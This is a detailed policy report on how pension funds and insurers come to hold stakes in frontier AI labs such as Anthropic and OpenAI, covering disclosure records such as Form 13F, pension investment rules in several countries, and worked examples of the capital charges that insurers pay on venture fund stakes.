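Form 13F is the main American record of who holds listed shares. Investment managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares must file it within 45 days of the end of each quarter, naming each company they hold shares in. The form doesn't cover private shares. Anthropic's shares should first appear in filings for the last quarter of 2026, due in mid-February 2027. An outside manager that holds them for a pension plan reports them under its own name, without identifying the plan.

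Anthropic's own disclosures fill few of these gaps. Crunchbase counts 148 investors in about 20 funding rounds, but no hedge fund or venture firm reached the 5% needed to be listed as a major shareholder in the prospectus, according to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Anticipate Anthropic IPO*.

Mutual funds are much easier to track. American ones regularly publish their full holdings, including private companies, so anyone can look up how much of a lab a particular Fidelity or T. Rowe Price fund owns and how the manager values the stake. The filings do not identify the fund's shareholders, who may be households saving on their own or members of a workplace retirement plan.

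Public pension plans publish annual reports, and most name the funds they have invested in. State public-records laws often require disclosure about those funds but not about the companies the funds hold. California's law, for example, requires public plans to release the name of each private fund, the commitment, the money paid in and out, the current value and the return. It exempts the fund's accounts and any record of the companies in its portfolio, so a plan can lawfully withhold the size of its stake in a lab even if it knows the exact figure.

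Take again the $100 million fund commitment that gives an institution $10 million of the fund's $500 million stake in a lab. While the lab stays private, the various records would show the following:

| Record | Who can read it | What it shows about the $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Form D | Anyone | The fund exists and has raised money |
| Form ADV | Anyone | The fund's size and number of owners |
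| Form PF, if the manager files it | Federal financial regulators | The percentage of the fund that each type of investor owns |
| Schedule BA, if the institution is a US insurer | Anyone | A $100 million commitment to the named fund |
| Look-through template, if it is an EU insurer | Its supervisor | $10 million within a larger total for unlisted US shares |
| Form 13F | Anyone | Nothing until the lab lists |
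| A California public plan's disclosures | Anyone | The named fund, the commitment and the return |
| The fund's own accounts | The fund's investors | The $500 million stake in the lab, by name |

Only the fund's accounts connect the institution to the lab. The institution usually has a copy, and an insurance regulator that can examine an insurer's books can ask to see it. A state could therefore find out what its insurers own in OpenAI without any new power over venture firms, but it would have to check each fund separately, which would be slow, and it would miss insurers based elsewhere. Nobody can add up the stakes of public pension plans in the same way.

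### When pension plans count their own AI holdings

Access to the records does not guarantee a clear answer either. The board of the Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association discussed its AI holdings in private markets in May 2026, and its chief investment officer, Jonathan Grabel, then led a review of the whole plan. Staff counted holdings from the bottom up and made a top-down estimate with help from MSCI, a financial data company. They concluded that 8% to 19% of the plan's holdings were related to AI, according to 赵 in *如何回避AI？* ("How to Avoid AI?"), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

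The top of that range is more than twice the bottom, a difference of $1.1 billion for every $10 billion in the plan, even though the institution has every reason to know its own AI exposure. Part of the reason is that investors have no agreed definition of AI exposure. A chip maker clearly counts, but a company that merely uses the technology might too. Neither end of the range separates out the money in frontier labs.

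Other institutions have tried different methods. Marsh, an investment adviser and manager formerly called Mercer, spent six months building a system in which AI agents work out where public and private companies get their revenue and profits. Markov Processes International, a financial analysis firm, instead inferred the exposure of about 50 large pension funds from how their returns moved. 赵 reports that the firm found almost no excess exposure on average, but rising excess exposure at the California Public Employees' Retirement System, mainly because of investments in large unlisted companies. This method is attractive to outsiders because it needs no list of holdings, but it cannot identify a stake in a particular lab.

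Rough knowledge can be enough for an investor to act on. Monte Tarbox, chief investment officer of the New York City Retirement Systems, recently turned down a private equity fund because it held too much AI, and he didn't need a precise figure to do so. He also said that nearly every fund the system commits to will add to its AI exposure, so a plan that refused them all would have few private-market funds left to invest in.

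The largest estimate comes from the Equable Institute, a non-profit that studies American public pensions. It put the holdings of 25 US plans in AI-related firms at between $578 billion and $707 billion, with only an incomplete count of private equity. Some of the difficulty lies in far simpler assets. Equable's executive director, Anthony Randazzo, said that some plans lack good regular reporting even on their listed shares, according to Royal (2026), in *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?*

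Most of Equable's total must be in listed companies rather than labs, because even its low end is about 19 times the venture portfolios of the ten largest US pension investors. Goldman Sachs estimates that businesses tied to AI infrastructure, such as chip makers and cloud companies, make up about 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A plan that tracks the index therefore has a large AI holding without having financed a lab, and a cap on "AI exposure" would mainly lead it to sell shares such as Nvidia's to other investors.

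## What rules govern pension funds that invest in venture capital?

Pension law in most rich countries regulates how a plan chooses its investments much more than which ones it chooses. A regulator can ask whether the people running a plan studied an investment, spread their risks and kept enough cash to pay pensions. It can seldom order them not to invest in a particular company. Britain passed a law in April 2026 that could make some workplace pension funds buy private assets, but even that power applies to broad types of asset.

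| Pension system | Who enforces the rules | What they limit | Could they reach a stake in one lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US private employers' plans | The Labor Department and, in some plans, members who sue | Careless or disloyal decisions | Only if the decision to buy was careless or disloyal |
| US state and local plans | Boards, legislatures and state courts | Varies by state, sometimes the share in private assets | Yes, if the board or legislature wants to |
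| Canada | Federal and provincial pension regulators | 10% of a plan in one company, 30% of a company's votes | In principle, but the labs are too big for the limits to matter |
| Australia | The national prudential regulator | Weak valuation and cash planning | Mainly through the value a fund puts on the stake |
| EU occupational funds | National regulators | Concentration and large unlisted holdings | After the purchase, if the stake is imprudent |
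| UK workplace savings | Two national regulators | Providers' freedom to avoid private assets, if ministers use the new power | No |

### The American prudence rule

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) is the federal law for private employers' plans. It requires fiduciaries, the people who control a plan's money or advise on it for a fee, to invest with the care and skill of a prudent person who knows the field, diversify the plan's holdings and act solely in the members' interest.

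The Labor Department explained the first duty in 1979, in a regulation that many people credit with bringing pension money into venture capital. A fiduciary must consider the facts that matter to an investment, including its role in the whole portfolio and how the risk of loss compares with the chance of gain, and then act accordingly. Courts judge how the fiduciary reached the decision with the information it had at the time, not whether the investment made or lost money. A plan that examined a lab carefully before investing could therefore lose its whole stake and still have acted prudently.

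ERISA does not ban any class of investment. The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), a proposed rule, says that fiduciaries have maximum discretion unless another law forbids the purchase, citing the Treasury's sanctions list as an example. A government that wanted to stop ERISA plans from investing in a particular lab would therefore have more success with sanctions law than with pension law.

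The Labor Department can investigate a plan and sue its fiduciaries, who are personally liable for losses they cause. Members can sue too, but in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020) the Supreme Court barred claims by retirees whose fixed pensions would stay the same whether they won or lost. So the department is the main enforcer for traditional pension plans, the kind most likely to be limited partners in a venture fund.

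The duty to act in members' interest could soon become stricter. On 23 November 2026 the Department of Labor proposed that fiduciaries may act only to provide members with retirement income and financial benefits (Almazora, 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*). Under the existing rule, from 2022, a fiduciary choosing between two financially equal investments may use other benefits as a tiebreaker. A plan's managers could therefore choose a fund because it doesn't hold a lab they consider dangerous. The proposal would remove the tiebreaker and apply the same financial standard to shareholder votes. Managers could still refuse to invest in a lab because they expected an accident or a lawsuit to destroy its value, but they would need a record of that financial reasoning.

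### When a fund manager owes duties to the plan

A pension plan that invests in a venture fund normally owns only its partnership interest. The general partner owes the plan whatever duties partnership law and the fund agreement impose, and ERISA does not govern how the fund is managed. However, the 1986 plan-assets regulation can treat the plan as owning a share of everything in the fund, which is known as look-through. Anyone who manages those assets then becomes an ERISA fiduciary.

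General partners try hard to avoid that status, partly because ERISA restricts deals between a plan and the people who manage its money. Decile Group, which sells services to venture managers, warns that the rules might prohibit carried interest and would make a fund "untenable" to operate. That isn't true of every kind of fund, since some hedge fund managers accept ERISA duties, but few venture firms want them.

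A fund can avoid ERISA's fiduciary rules mainly by keeping ERISA investors below 25% of every class of its interests or by qualifying as a venture capital operating company.

Take a $1 billion fund with one class of interests, each worth what its owner has committed:

| Investor | Commitment | Counts towards the 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| General partner and its affiliates | $20 million | No, and it comes out of the total |
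| Corporate pension plans | $200 million | Yes |
| Individual retirement accounts | $20 million | Yes |
| State pension plans | $400 million | No |
| A Canadian pension plan | $100 million | No |
| Endowments and wealthy families | $260 million | No |

The calculation excludes the general partner's own money, leaving $980 million. Of that, $220 million, or 22.4%, counts toward the 25% threshold, so the fund passes. The general partner has to repeat the calculation whenever anyone acquires an interest in the fund. The fund could take just under $33.3 million more from corporate plans and stay below 25%.

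State and foreign plans used to count toward the limit. The official text, eCFR's *Definition of “plan assets”*, still includes them, and in one of its examples a government plan's 15% pushes a fund over the limit. Congress overrode that part in 2006 by restricting the count to plans that ERISA governs, individual retirement accounts and similar arrangements, and funds that hold such money. Under the old definition, the fund in the table would have been far over the limit, at 73%.

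The change makes sense as pension law. ERISA does not protect members of state or foreign plans, so counting those plans could put duties on managers even when private plans held only a small share of the fund. The change also lets a general partner fill a fund with public pension money without approaching the limit. In the SEC's figures for large private equity funds, state and local plans owned 16.4% and all other pension plans 6.7%. Even if ERISA governed all of those other plans, the average fund would be well below the limit.

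A fund of funds now counts only in proportion to the share its ERISA investors own. If they own 40% of it, its $100 million commitment to a venture fund counts as $40 million. If they own 20%, the fund of funds is under the limit and none of its commitment counts.

### The venture exemption and the single-lab vehicle

A fund that expects more ERISA money can use the other exemption. On the day of its first long-term investment, at least half of its assets, measured at cost and excluding cash awaiting use, must be in operating companies where it has management rights. An operating company mainly makes or sells something other than investments. Each year, the fund must meet the 50% test again on at least one day within a window of up to 90 days, as FBT Gibbons' *Navigating the Plan Asset Rules* explains. It must also exercise its management rights in at least one company each year.

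Management rights are contractual rights, directly between the fund and the company, to take a substantial part in running the company or to influence how others run it. In practice this requirement is not demanding. Venture funds ask each company to sign a standard letter, which typically lets the fund consult the executives and inspect the books. In one of the regulation's examples, a manager that regularly advises only one of its companies still qualifies.

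A venture fund that invested early in Anthropic would not lose its exemption just because the lab went public, either. If a fund's management rights end because a company goes public, the fund can keep counting the holding toward the exemption until ten years after it first invested or 30 months after the rights ended, whichever is later.

The exemption works less well for a vehicle that holds shares in a single lab. An ordinary fund with a tenth of its money in the lab can meet the 50% test with its other companies, even if the lab doesn't sign a letter. A single-lab vehicle has no other companies to count, so none of its assets qualify without the letter.

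The lab may well refuse, because it gains little by giving rights to one more small shareholder when a growth round has more buyers than it needs. The rights have to be direct, so the main fund's letter doesn't cover a separate vehicle. If the vehicle buys shares from a former employee, the lab may not be a party to the sale, and if it buys into someone else's vehicle, it may have no contract with the lab.

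Two other provisions block workarounds. If a general partner has its main fund issue a class of interests whose value depends only on the lab, the regulation treats the lab shares as a separate entity. If one plan, or a related group of plans, owns all of a vehicle, look-through applies whatever the vehicle holds.

The usual solution is to keep ERISA investors under 25% of the vehicle and offer the rest to state plans, sovereign funds and families. Private plans lose a co-investment, but the lab still gets its money. A plan could also buy the shares directly, since a lab that sells AI services is itself an operating company. Seward & Kissel's *Applying ERISA’s Plan Asset Regulation* (2015) notes that whether a company qualifies as an operating company is a question of fact, though usually a straightforward one.

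The Labor Department could tighten the venture exemption by regulation, for example by requiring more than a letter. It could not abolish the 25% test, because that test has been in the statute since 2006. A typical venture firm would then rely on the 25% test, which its funds probably already pass.

### State and local plans

In *DOL to Unleash New Investment Opportunities for 401(k) Participants*, Americans for Tax Reform, which supports private equity in retirement accounts, describes state plans as free from ERISA's legal burdens, which it says hold back other savers. States' own prudence rules often resemble ERISA's, but who applies them varies widely by state.

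New York's elected state comptroller is the sole trustee of the main state fund. The California Public Employees' Retirement System has a 13-member board. Plan members elect six, and the state's elected treasurer and controller hold seats because of their offices. California's constitution gives the board full authority over investments but lets the legislature prohibit some in the public interest. North Carolina's treasurer controlled investments alone until the legislature handed them to the new agency and its board.

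Some states also cap private assets by law. In 2012, Georgia first allowed its larger state plans to invest in private funds, up to 5% of their assets, but it excluded the teachers' plan, the largest state plan. Elsewhere, the cap is usually a target range that the plan's board sets and can change at its next meeting.

Caps like these are a poor tool for controlling exposure to a lab because they apply to asset classes, and someone has to classify each holding. For example, a cap on private equity or venture capital might not cover North Carolina's technology co-investment, because the state counts it as public equity.

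Federal authorities have only indirect powers over these plans. The IRS can act against a plan that breaks the conditions for its tax exemption, and the SEC can pursue a state that misleads buyers of its bonds about pension debts, but neither supervises a plan's investments. Enforcement falls to state auditors, attorneys general and plan members who sue.

A public plan can refuse to invest in an AI lab more easily than most supervised institutions can be forced to refuse. New York's comptroller, for example, could make that decision alone, subject to the duty of prudence. Getting many plans to do the same is harder, because the United States has thousands of them and their boards answer to different voters, unions and legislatures.

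### Private assets in workplace savings accounts

Most American workers in private firms no longer build up a traditional pension. Instead, they have a 401(k) account, choose from funds that the employer's fiduciaries select, and bear any losses themselves. These and similar accounts hold more than $14 trillion, according to Valdés Viera's *The Private Equity 401(k) Trap*. One per cent of that is $140 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its last three private rounds.

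Very little 401(k) money seems to be in private companies so far. But GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in November 2026 that little is known about how much private equity the plans hold (*401(k) Plan Investments*).

President Trump signed an executive order on 7 August 2025 that told the Labor Department to make private assets easier to offer and to reduce the risk of lawsuits. Five days later the department withdrew a 2021 statement that had cautioned most 401(k) fiduciaries against private equity. At the end of March 2026 it proposed a rule that it estimates could widen the choices of more than 90 million people.

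The proposal lists six factors for a fiduciary to examine before adding a fund to the menu: performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, a suitable benchmark and complexity. If the fiduciary examines a factor thoroughly and objectively, a court should presume that its judgement on that factor was reasonable. This protection, called a safe harbour, would cover every kind of fund on the menu.

Lab shares would most likely enter a retirement plan through a target-date fund, which moves a worker's money into safer assets as retirement approaches and could keep some of it in private equity. Workers can usually switch funds or withdraw on any day, but nobody can reliably sell private shares that fast. Under the proposal, not everything in a fund has to be easy to sell, but the manager should have a programme for meeting withdrawals like the one the SEC requires of mutual funds.

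Valuation could be harder. In one of the proposal's approved examples, an independent process values the private shares at least once a quarter. Anthropic's existing shares rose about 2.4-fold between its February and May rounds. Suppose a fund had 2% of its assets in Anthropic and still used the February price just before the May round. At the May price, the stake would have been worth about 4.7% of the fund's old value, so the fund would have priced its units roughly 2.7% too low. Workers who left that day would have lost the difference to those who stayed or joined.

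The critics' main objection is that the proposal seeks to limit savers' ability to sue, as the Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2026), a watchdog group, says in its comment letter. Valdés Viera adds that private equity firms want new buyers for investments they are struggling to sell. On lawsuits, the department replies that many target well-run plans and fail only after an expensive defence. Antonelli (2026), a Georgetown researcher who supports the rule, argues in *Should you fear private market assets in your 401(k)?* that it would clarify fiduciaries' legal position.

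Research on returns does not settle the dispute. GAO reviewed studies of private equity funds and found no consensus on whether they outperform listed shares, with some studies finding that they do and others that they fall behind after accounting for fees or risk. The legal protection may also be weaker than either side suggests. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) expects the rule to make little difference to whether investment lawsuits survive an early motion to dismiss, and judges may decide for themselves how much weight to give the department's view of prudence.

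The final version reached the White House for review on 5 November 2026 and was still unreleased on 9 November, according to *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026), an article on the trade site HedgeCo. On 24 November, Almazora described the administration's work on private assets as continuing. If the rule takes the proposed form, workers' savings will reach the labs more easily, but the rule will not give the department any say over which labs a fund invests in.

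### Canada's numerical limits

Canada still sets fixed limits alongside its prudence rule. A pension plan may put no more than 10% of its assets into one company and its affiliates, and it may not hold more than 30% of the votes that elect a company's directors, with exceptions for some property, resource and investment companies.

The limits come from federal regulations, which apply directly to plans in federally regulated industries such as banking, airlines and telecommunications. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions supervises those plans. Most provinces have adopted the same investment rules for the plans they regulate, so the limits also apply to Ontario Teachers', which Ontario's regulator supervises. Separate regulations set similar limits for CPP Investments, which invests for the national pension scheme.

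These rules apply to each holding, but they are very loose for an investment in a frontier lab. Ontario Teachers' had about C$266 billion at the end of 2024, so the 10% limit would have let it put more than C$26 billion into Anthropic, which is more than Anthropic raised from all investors in Series F, when the plan invested. The 30% voting limit is even less likely to matter, because Anthropic's founders control just over half the general vote and the company is worth over $1 trillion. That limit is more of a nuisance for a large plan that wants to lead the financing of a small start-up.

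*The Future of Canadian Pension Governance*, by the law firm Blakes, describes a federal proposal to remove the 30% rule for investments in Canadian entities, though the term "Canadian entity" has no settled definition. The change would help a plan that wanted control of a Canadian AI company, but would not make it easier to buy American labs.

As of early 2026, the regulations did not yet include the change. The official text of Department of Justice Canada's *Pension Benefits Standards Regulations, 1985*, as of 18 February, was last amended in May 2024. An amendment of 30 March, in Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Pension Benefits Standards Regulations, 1985* (2026), deals with plan members who cannot be found.

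Blakes also describes proposed rules under which federally regulated plans with more than C$500 million in assets would report on their investments to the Superintendent for publication. In its 2024 budget, the government envisioned totals by country and asset type, so the reports could show how much private equity a plan owns in the United States but probably not how much of OpenAI it owns.

The Canadian government has tried to attract pension funds to venture capital rather than require them to invest. The Ontario Bar Association's *What's New in Pension and Benefits* (2026) lists federal funding for a new fund of funds for this purpose at the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada.

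### Australia's rules on valuation and cash

Australian employers pay into superannuation funds, where most workers have individual accounts and can move their money to another fund. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, or APRA, licenses the trustees who run the larger funds, examines them and can direct them to fix problems. Its investment standard does not cap venture capital, but trustees must have a sound method for valuing unlisted assets, test how their portfolios would perform in a crisis, and plan for large withdrawals.

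APRA cares about this because members join, leave and switch at prices that depend on the trustee's valuations. Funds may also need to raise cash quickly. In 2020 the government let people hurt by the pandemic withdraw up to A$20,000 each, and funds had to find billions of dollars within months. APRA reviewed 23 trustees in 2024 and found that more than half needed to materially improve how they governed valuations or liquidity.

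Under these standards, APRA would pay attention to a stake in a lab if it were large or its price looked out of date. APRA could press the trustee to revalue the stake or hold more cash, which might persuade a cautious trustee to buy less. But it would struggle to treat a concern about AI safety as a valuation problem.

Australia also tests the main savings products against market indexes each year. A product that fails two years running can't take new members. Trustees therefore have a reason to avoid unusual bets, including a big holding in one private company, even where APRA would allow them.

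### The European prudent-person rule

The European Union's directive on occupational pension funds (IORP II) requires funds to invest as a prudent person would, in the long-term interest of members. They must diversify, invest mainly on regulated markets and keep unlisted assets to prudent levels. The directive does not define a prudent level, and national regulators such as the Dutch central bank judge each fund.

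Member states can add stricter limits of their own, within bounds, but the directive forbids them to make a fund seek approval before it invests or give systematic notice of its investment decisions. A regulator can challenge a fund whose stake in an AI lab has become too large, but it cannot require pension funds to get permission before investing in AI companies unless the EU changes the directive.

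European funds have more freedom than ERISA plans to refuse, on their own initiative, to invest in a lab. The directive expressly allows them to consider the long-term effects of their investments on environmental, social and governance factors, within the limits of the prudent-person rule. A Dutch fund worried about a lab's governance could cite that concern without having to justify its refusal on financial grounds alone.

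In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the directive, partly to make it easier for pension funds to buy shares, including those of private companies.

### Britain's power to require private investment

British employers must enrol most of their workers in a workplace pension, and most of those workers leave their money in the provider's default fund. In May 2025, 17 providers signed the Mansion House Accord, aiming to hold at least 10% of their main default funds in private markets by 2030, with at least half of that in the United Kingdom. The Accord is voluntary and leaves providers free to put members' interests first.

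The government also wanted a power to make providers do it. By 27 April 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, this was the only part of the Pension Schemes Bill on which the two houses of Parliament still disagreed. The House of Lords gave way the next day, after the bill had gone back and forth four times and ministers had agreed to tighter limits. The bill became law on 29 April.

Stapleton, in *Parliament agrees Pension Schemes Bill paving way for Royal Assent*, and Burness Paull's *Pension Schemes Bill receives Royal Assent* (2026) set out the power's final form:

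- It covers the main default funds of two kinds of workplace scheme, master trusts and group personal pensions.
- Ministers can require at most 10% of a default fund to go into the chosen assets, and at most 5% into British ones.
- They can use it only once, and not before 1 January 2028.
- It lapses in 2032 if they haven't used it, and disappears in 2035 even if they have.

These figures match the Accord's, and the power is a threat to providers who don't keep to the Accord. IPE, a pensions magazine, describes the power as available if voluntary investment proves insufficient. The power needs regulations before it can bind anyone, as does most of the rest of the Act, according to Clifford Chance's *Pension Schemes Bill gains Royal Assent* (2026).

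Opponents objected that investment decisions belong to the people who owe duties to savers. Fidelity's *Pension Schemes Bill finalised by Parliament* says schemes should retain that responsibility and that Fidelity, a large provider, will keep watching for future intervention. Savers may also overpay if every provider has to buy British private assets by the same date, because sellers will know about the deadline. Private funds also charge more than index funds, and savers pay those charges whether or not the returns justify them.

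Ministers answer the first point with a savers' interest test, which they strengthened during the final negotiations. It is meant to protect a scheme whose members would lose out. They answer the fear of a wider precedent with the caps and expiry dates. They justify having the power by arguing that providers compete for employers' business mainly on low charges. If only one provider buys costlier assets, it may lose customers even if its savers would do better in the long run. A common minimum removes that disadvantage.

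That last argument is a fair reason to push providers towards private assets, but a much weaker reason to favour British ones, because savers gain nothing from a company being British unless it also earns more. The British share makes more sense as industrial policy.

Pension funds could put large sums into private assets without much of the money reaching a frontier lab. According to Linklaters' *Pension Schemes Act 2026* summary, most providers will need at least £25 billion in their main default arrangement by 2030. A fund of exactly that size could have to hold £2.5 billion in private assets, up to £1.25 billion of it in Britain. If it put a tenth of the £2.5 billion into venture capital and a tenth of that into one lab, the lab would get £25 million.

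The Pensions Regulator, which oversees master trusts, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees group personal pensions, would enforce any requirement. Providers that failed to meet it could lose the right to take automatically enrolled workers. But the power only lets ministers set minimum holdings for types of asset. A provider could meet the requirement entirely with property, infrastructure and loans, and ministers could not use the power to stop a pension fund from investing in a lab.

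## What does a stake in a venture fund cost an insurer in capital?

Pension regulators mostly ask whether a plan chose its investments carefully. Insurance regulators also make risky investments more expensive to own by requiring insurers that buy them to hold more capital. For a typical American life insurer, a $100 million stake in a venture fund adds about $14 million to the capital requirement. In Europe the figure can be three times as high. Neither system has a separate charge for AI, so a fund full of lab shares has the same capital requirement as any other venture fund.

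### Why insurers hold capital

Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of assets and owes its policyholders $900 million. The other $100 million is its capital. If its assets lose 10% of their value, the capital is gone, and any further loss falls on policyholders or on the state guaranty funds that protect them.

Regulators therefore set a capital charge for each type of asset. A 30% charge on a $100 million stake comes to $30 million. The insurer keeps this money and can hold it in bonds, but it can't use the same capital to back more policies or other risky assets. The cost of the charge is the return that shareholders still expect on that capital.

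American states set insurers' capital requirements with a common formula, which they maintain through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). An insurer whose capital falls below the requirement must first give its regulator a plan to fix this, and if its capital falls to the lowest level in the rules, the regulator must take control of it, according to the NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee* (2026) papers.

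Few insurers trigger any of the formula's warning levels. At the end of 2025, 9 of 715 life insurers had done so, according to the NAIC's *Aggregated Life RBC and Annual Statement Data* (2026). Among property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars and businesses, 42 of 2,575 had done so, according to the NAIC's *Aggregated P&C RBC Data* (2026).

### What American insurers own

US insurers held $224.3 billion of private equity at the end of 2025, according to the Schedule BA filings analyzed in *Double-Digit Increase in U.S. Insurers' Other Long-Term Invested Assets* (Vento and Wong, 2026). Life insurers owned $170.5 billion of it, property insurers $43.5 billion and health insurers $10.3 billion. The total had grown by about 27% in five years but was still only 2.3% of insurers' cash and investments, which the NAIC puts at $9.6 trillion.

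The published totals don't show how much of the $224.3 billion is in venture capital or AI. Vento and Wong say only that leveraged buyouts were the largest strategy, and the insurers' own filings list the funds but not the companies in them.

The total at least makes it plausible that insurers hold a modest stake in the labs. The low estimate for Anthropic's Series H assumed that insurers supplied $1.9 billion, which is less than 1% of their private equity holdings.

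### State limits on unlisted shares

Before the capital formula matters, an insurer has to be allowed to own the stake at all. Nine US jurisdictions, including Illinois and Kentucky, use an NAIC model law with fixed limits, and California, Delaware and New York have detailed limits of their own. Young sets out the model law's main limits for life insurers, which are percentages of admitted assets, the assets that regulators accept as available to pay claims:

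- All unlisted shares and private fund stakes together can make up at most 5%.
- Investments in any one issuer and its affiliates can make up at most 3%.
- Two extra allowances let an insurer exceed the limits on a type of asset, and the larger can add up to 10%.

A life insurer with $60 billion of admitted assets could therefore hold $3 billion of unlisted equity, and $1.8 billion from one issuer, before using the extra allowances. A $100 million fund stake would use a thirtieth of the $3 billion limit. The issuer of a fund stake is the fund, not the lab it invests in, so the 3% limit does little to restrict how much of a lab the insurer owns through several funds.

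Property insurers face a stricter rule because their claims are harder to predict. They must cover their expected claims and similar liabilities with cash, rated bonds and listed shares, and can put only what is left into private funds. A few states, such as Ohio and Minnesota, rely more on a prudence rule, though they cap equity at 20% of admitted assets for life insurers and 25% for property insurers.

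A state legislature could lower any of these limits, but that would restrict private equity of every kind, as Georgia's cap does for its pension plans.

### A $100 million stake in the American formula

The formula pages in the NAIC's *Life Risk-Based Capital (E) Working Group* (2026) papers list a 30% capital charge for life insurers' private equity interests in Schedule BA. The best-rated bonds carry a charge of 0.158%, so moving $100 million from those bonds into a venture fund raises the charge from $158,000 to $30 million. The charge applies to the stake's current carrying value, so an insurer that has promised a fund $100 million but has paid in only $20 million starts with a charge of about $6 million.

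The formula then reduces the $30 million in two steps. First it takes off 21% for tax, because a loss would lower the insurer's tax bill. That leaves $23.7 million.

The second step accounts for diversification. A stock market crash, a wave of loan defaults and a surge in deaths are unlikely to happen together, so the formula squares the amount for each main group of risks, adds the squares and takes the square root. It then adds two other items in full, mainly the risk from affiliated companies and general business risk.

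Take an insurer one-hundredth the size of the whole US life industry, with the industry's mix of risks. Its requirement for credit and interest-rate risk is $860 million, for equity risk $656 million and for insurance risk $311 million. The combined figure before it buys the stake is:

√(860² + 656² + 311²) = $1,125 million

The stake raises equity risk by $23.7 million:

√(860² + 679.7² + 311²) = $1,139 million

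The requirement rises by $14 million, less than half the original $30 million. The saving is larger for an insurer with little equity than for one whose main risk is already the stock market.

Property insurers start from a lower charge of 20%, according to the instructions in the NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2024). If the fund is among the insurer's ten largest exposures, the charge can rise to 30%. The formula for property insurers also uses a square root but has no separate tax step.

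| | Life insurer | Property insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | $100 million | $100 million |
| Charge before adjustments | $30 million | $20 million |
| After tax | $23.7 million | No such step |
| Increase in the requirement after diversification | $14.0 million | $12.4 million |
| Extra capital to keep the industry's average capital ratio | $62 million | $40 million |

The two types of insurer end up with nearly the same increase, even though one charge is half as large again as the other.

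The last row is much higher because most insurers hold far more capital than the formula requires. Regulators measure an insurer's capital against half of the full requirement, the level at which they can take control. Life insurers together held 885% of that level at the end of 2025, and property insurers 642%. A life insurer that wanted to stay at 885% after buying the stake would need another $62 million. No rule requires it to stay there, and the NAIC papers say the formula sets minimum thresholds, not targets. An insurer with plenty of spare capital might act as if the stake needed almost no extra capital, while one worried about its credit rating might treat the $62 million as compulsory.

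Young notes that property insurers face a smaller charge on shares in an operating company than on a private equity fund, so buying a lab's shares directly could require less capital than buying them through a venture fund. Life insurers get no such discount, and a stock market listing doesn't necessarily lower their charge. The life formula starts with a 30% charge on listed shares, then adjusts it to between 22.5% and 45% depending on how strongly the insurer's holdings move with the market. A life insurer holding volatile technology shares could therefore need more capital after the companies list than before.

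### Europe and Britain

The European Union's insurance rules, known as Solvency II, aim to make insurers hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The standard capital charge on unlisted equity is 49%, before an adjustment of up to 10 percentage points either way. The adjustment raises the charge after share prices rise and lowers it after they fall, so that insurers are under less pressure to sell in a crash.

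Some funds, including closed-ended funds established in the EU that do not borrow, qualify for the 39% charge that normally applies to listed shares. A European insurer that invests in the Luxembourg version of an American venture fund may therefore need a fifth less capital than one that invests in the Delaware version, even if both own the same shares in a lab.

Equity that an insurer commits to hold for the long term carries a charge of 22%. The insurer must plan to keep the holdings for more than five years on average and show that it could avoid selling them under stress. The argument for the discount is that a fall in price does less harm to an owner that can wait for a recovery. That is reasonable for a broad portfolio, but much less so for a single start-up, which may never recover. For now, unlisted companies qualify only if their head office is in the European Economic Area, so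 a direct stake in Mistral could get the 22% charge but one in OpenAI could not.

These rules change on 30 January 2027, when a revised directive takes effect. An insurer seeking the long-term charge will have to show that it could avoid forced sales for five years instead of ten. It will also be able to apply the tests to some types of fund as a whole. The cyclical adjustment will widen to 13 points either way, but the standard charges will stay the same.

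The European formula also allows for diversification, but it assumes a 25% correlation between market losses and life insurance losses. If an insurer's capital requirement is $600 million for market risk and $400 million for life insurance risk, the combined requirement is $800 million. Each extra dollar required for market risk then adds about 88 cents to the total.

| European charge | Before diversification | After diversification |
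|---|---|---|
| Standard, 49% | $49 million | About $43 million |
| Long-term, 22% | $22 million | About $19 million |

These figures exclude any offset between equity and other market risks, and any tax relief, so the actual cost would be somewhat lower. They are also not fully comparable with the American figures, because European supervisors aim for a different level of safety. Still, the long-term charge brings a European insurer's cost fairly close to an American insurer's.

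Britain kept the 49% charge when it finished rewriting its version of the rules at the end of 2024. Its main reforms reduced an extra reserve called the risk margin and let life insurers count a wider range of assets towards a benefit called the matching adjustment. That benefit requires predictable payments, which venture funds don't provide. Many of Britain's largest insurers calculate their capital with their own models, approved by the regulator, so their charge on a venture stake may differ.

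### What a doubled charge would do

A higher charge discourages an investment by raising the return the insurer needs from it. The size of the effect depends on the return the insurer's shareholders expect, known as the cost of equity. The insurance rating agency AM Best puts it at 8.18% for property insurers in *US Property/Casualty and Health Insurers Exceed Cost of Capital* (2026), and its figures imply 10.45% for life insurers.

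If regulators doubled the life charge on the $100 million stake from 30% to 60%, the requirement would rise by another $14.3 million. At 10.45%, that would cost the insurer $1.5 million a year, so the stake would have to earn an extra 1.5 percentage points.

| Insurer | Charge | Extra annual return needed, holding only the required capital | Extra annual return needed, keeping the average capital ratio |
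|---|---|---|---|
| US life | 30% to 60% | 1.5 points | 6.6 points |
| US property | 20% to 40% | 1.0 point | 3.3 points |
| EU life | 49% to 98% | 4.5 points, if its capital also costs 10.45% | Not estimated |

All these figures are on the high side because they assume the extra capital earns nothing. If it earned 5% in bonds, the American life insurer would need only 0.8 to 3.5 extra points. The 6.6-point figure is also unlikely because it requires the insurer to hold $125 million of capital against an asset that can't lose more than $100 million. Most boards would probably let the capital ratio fall before doing that.

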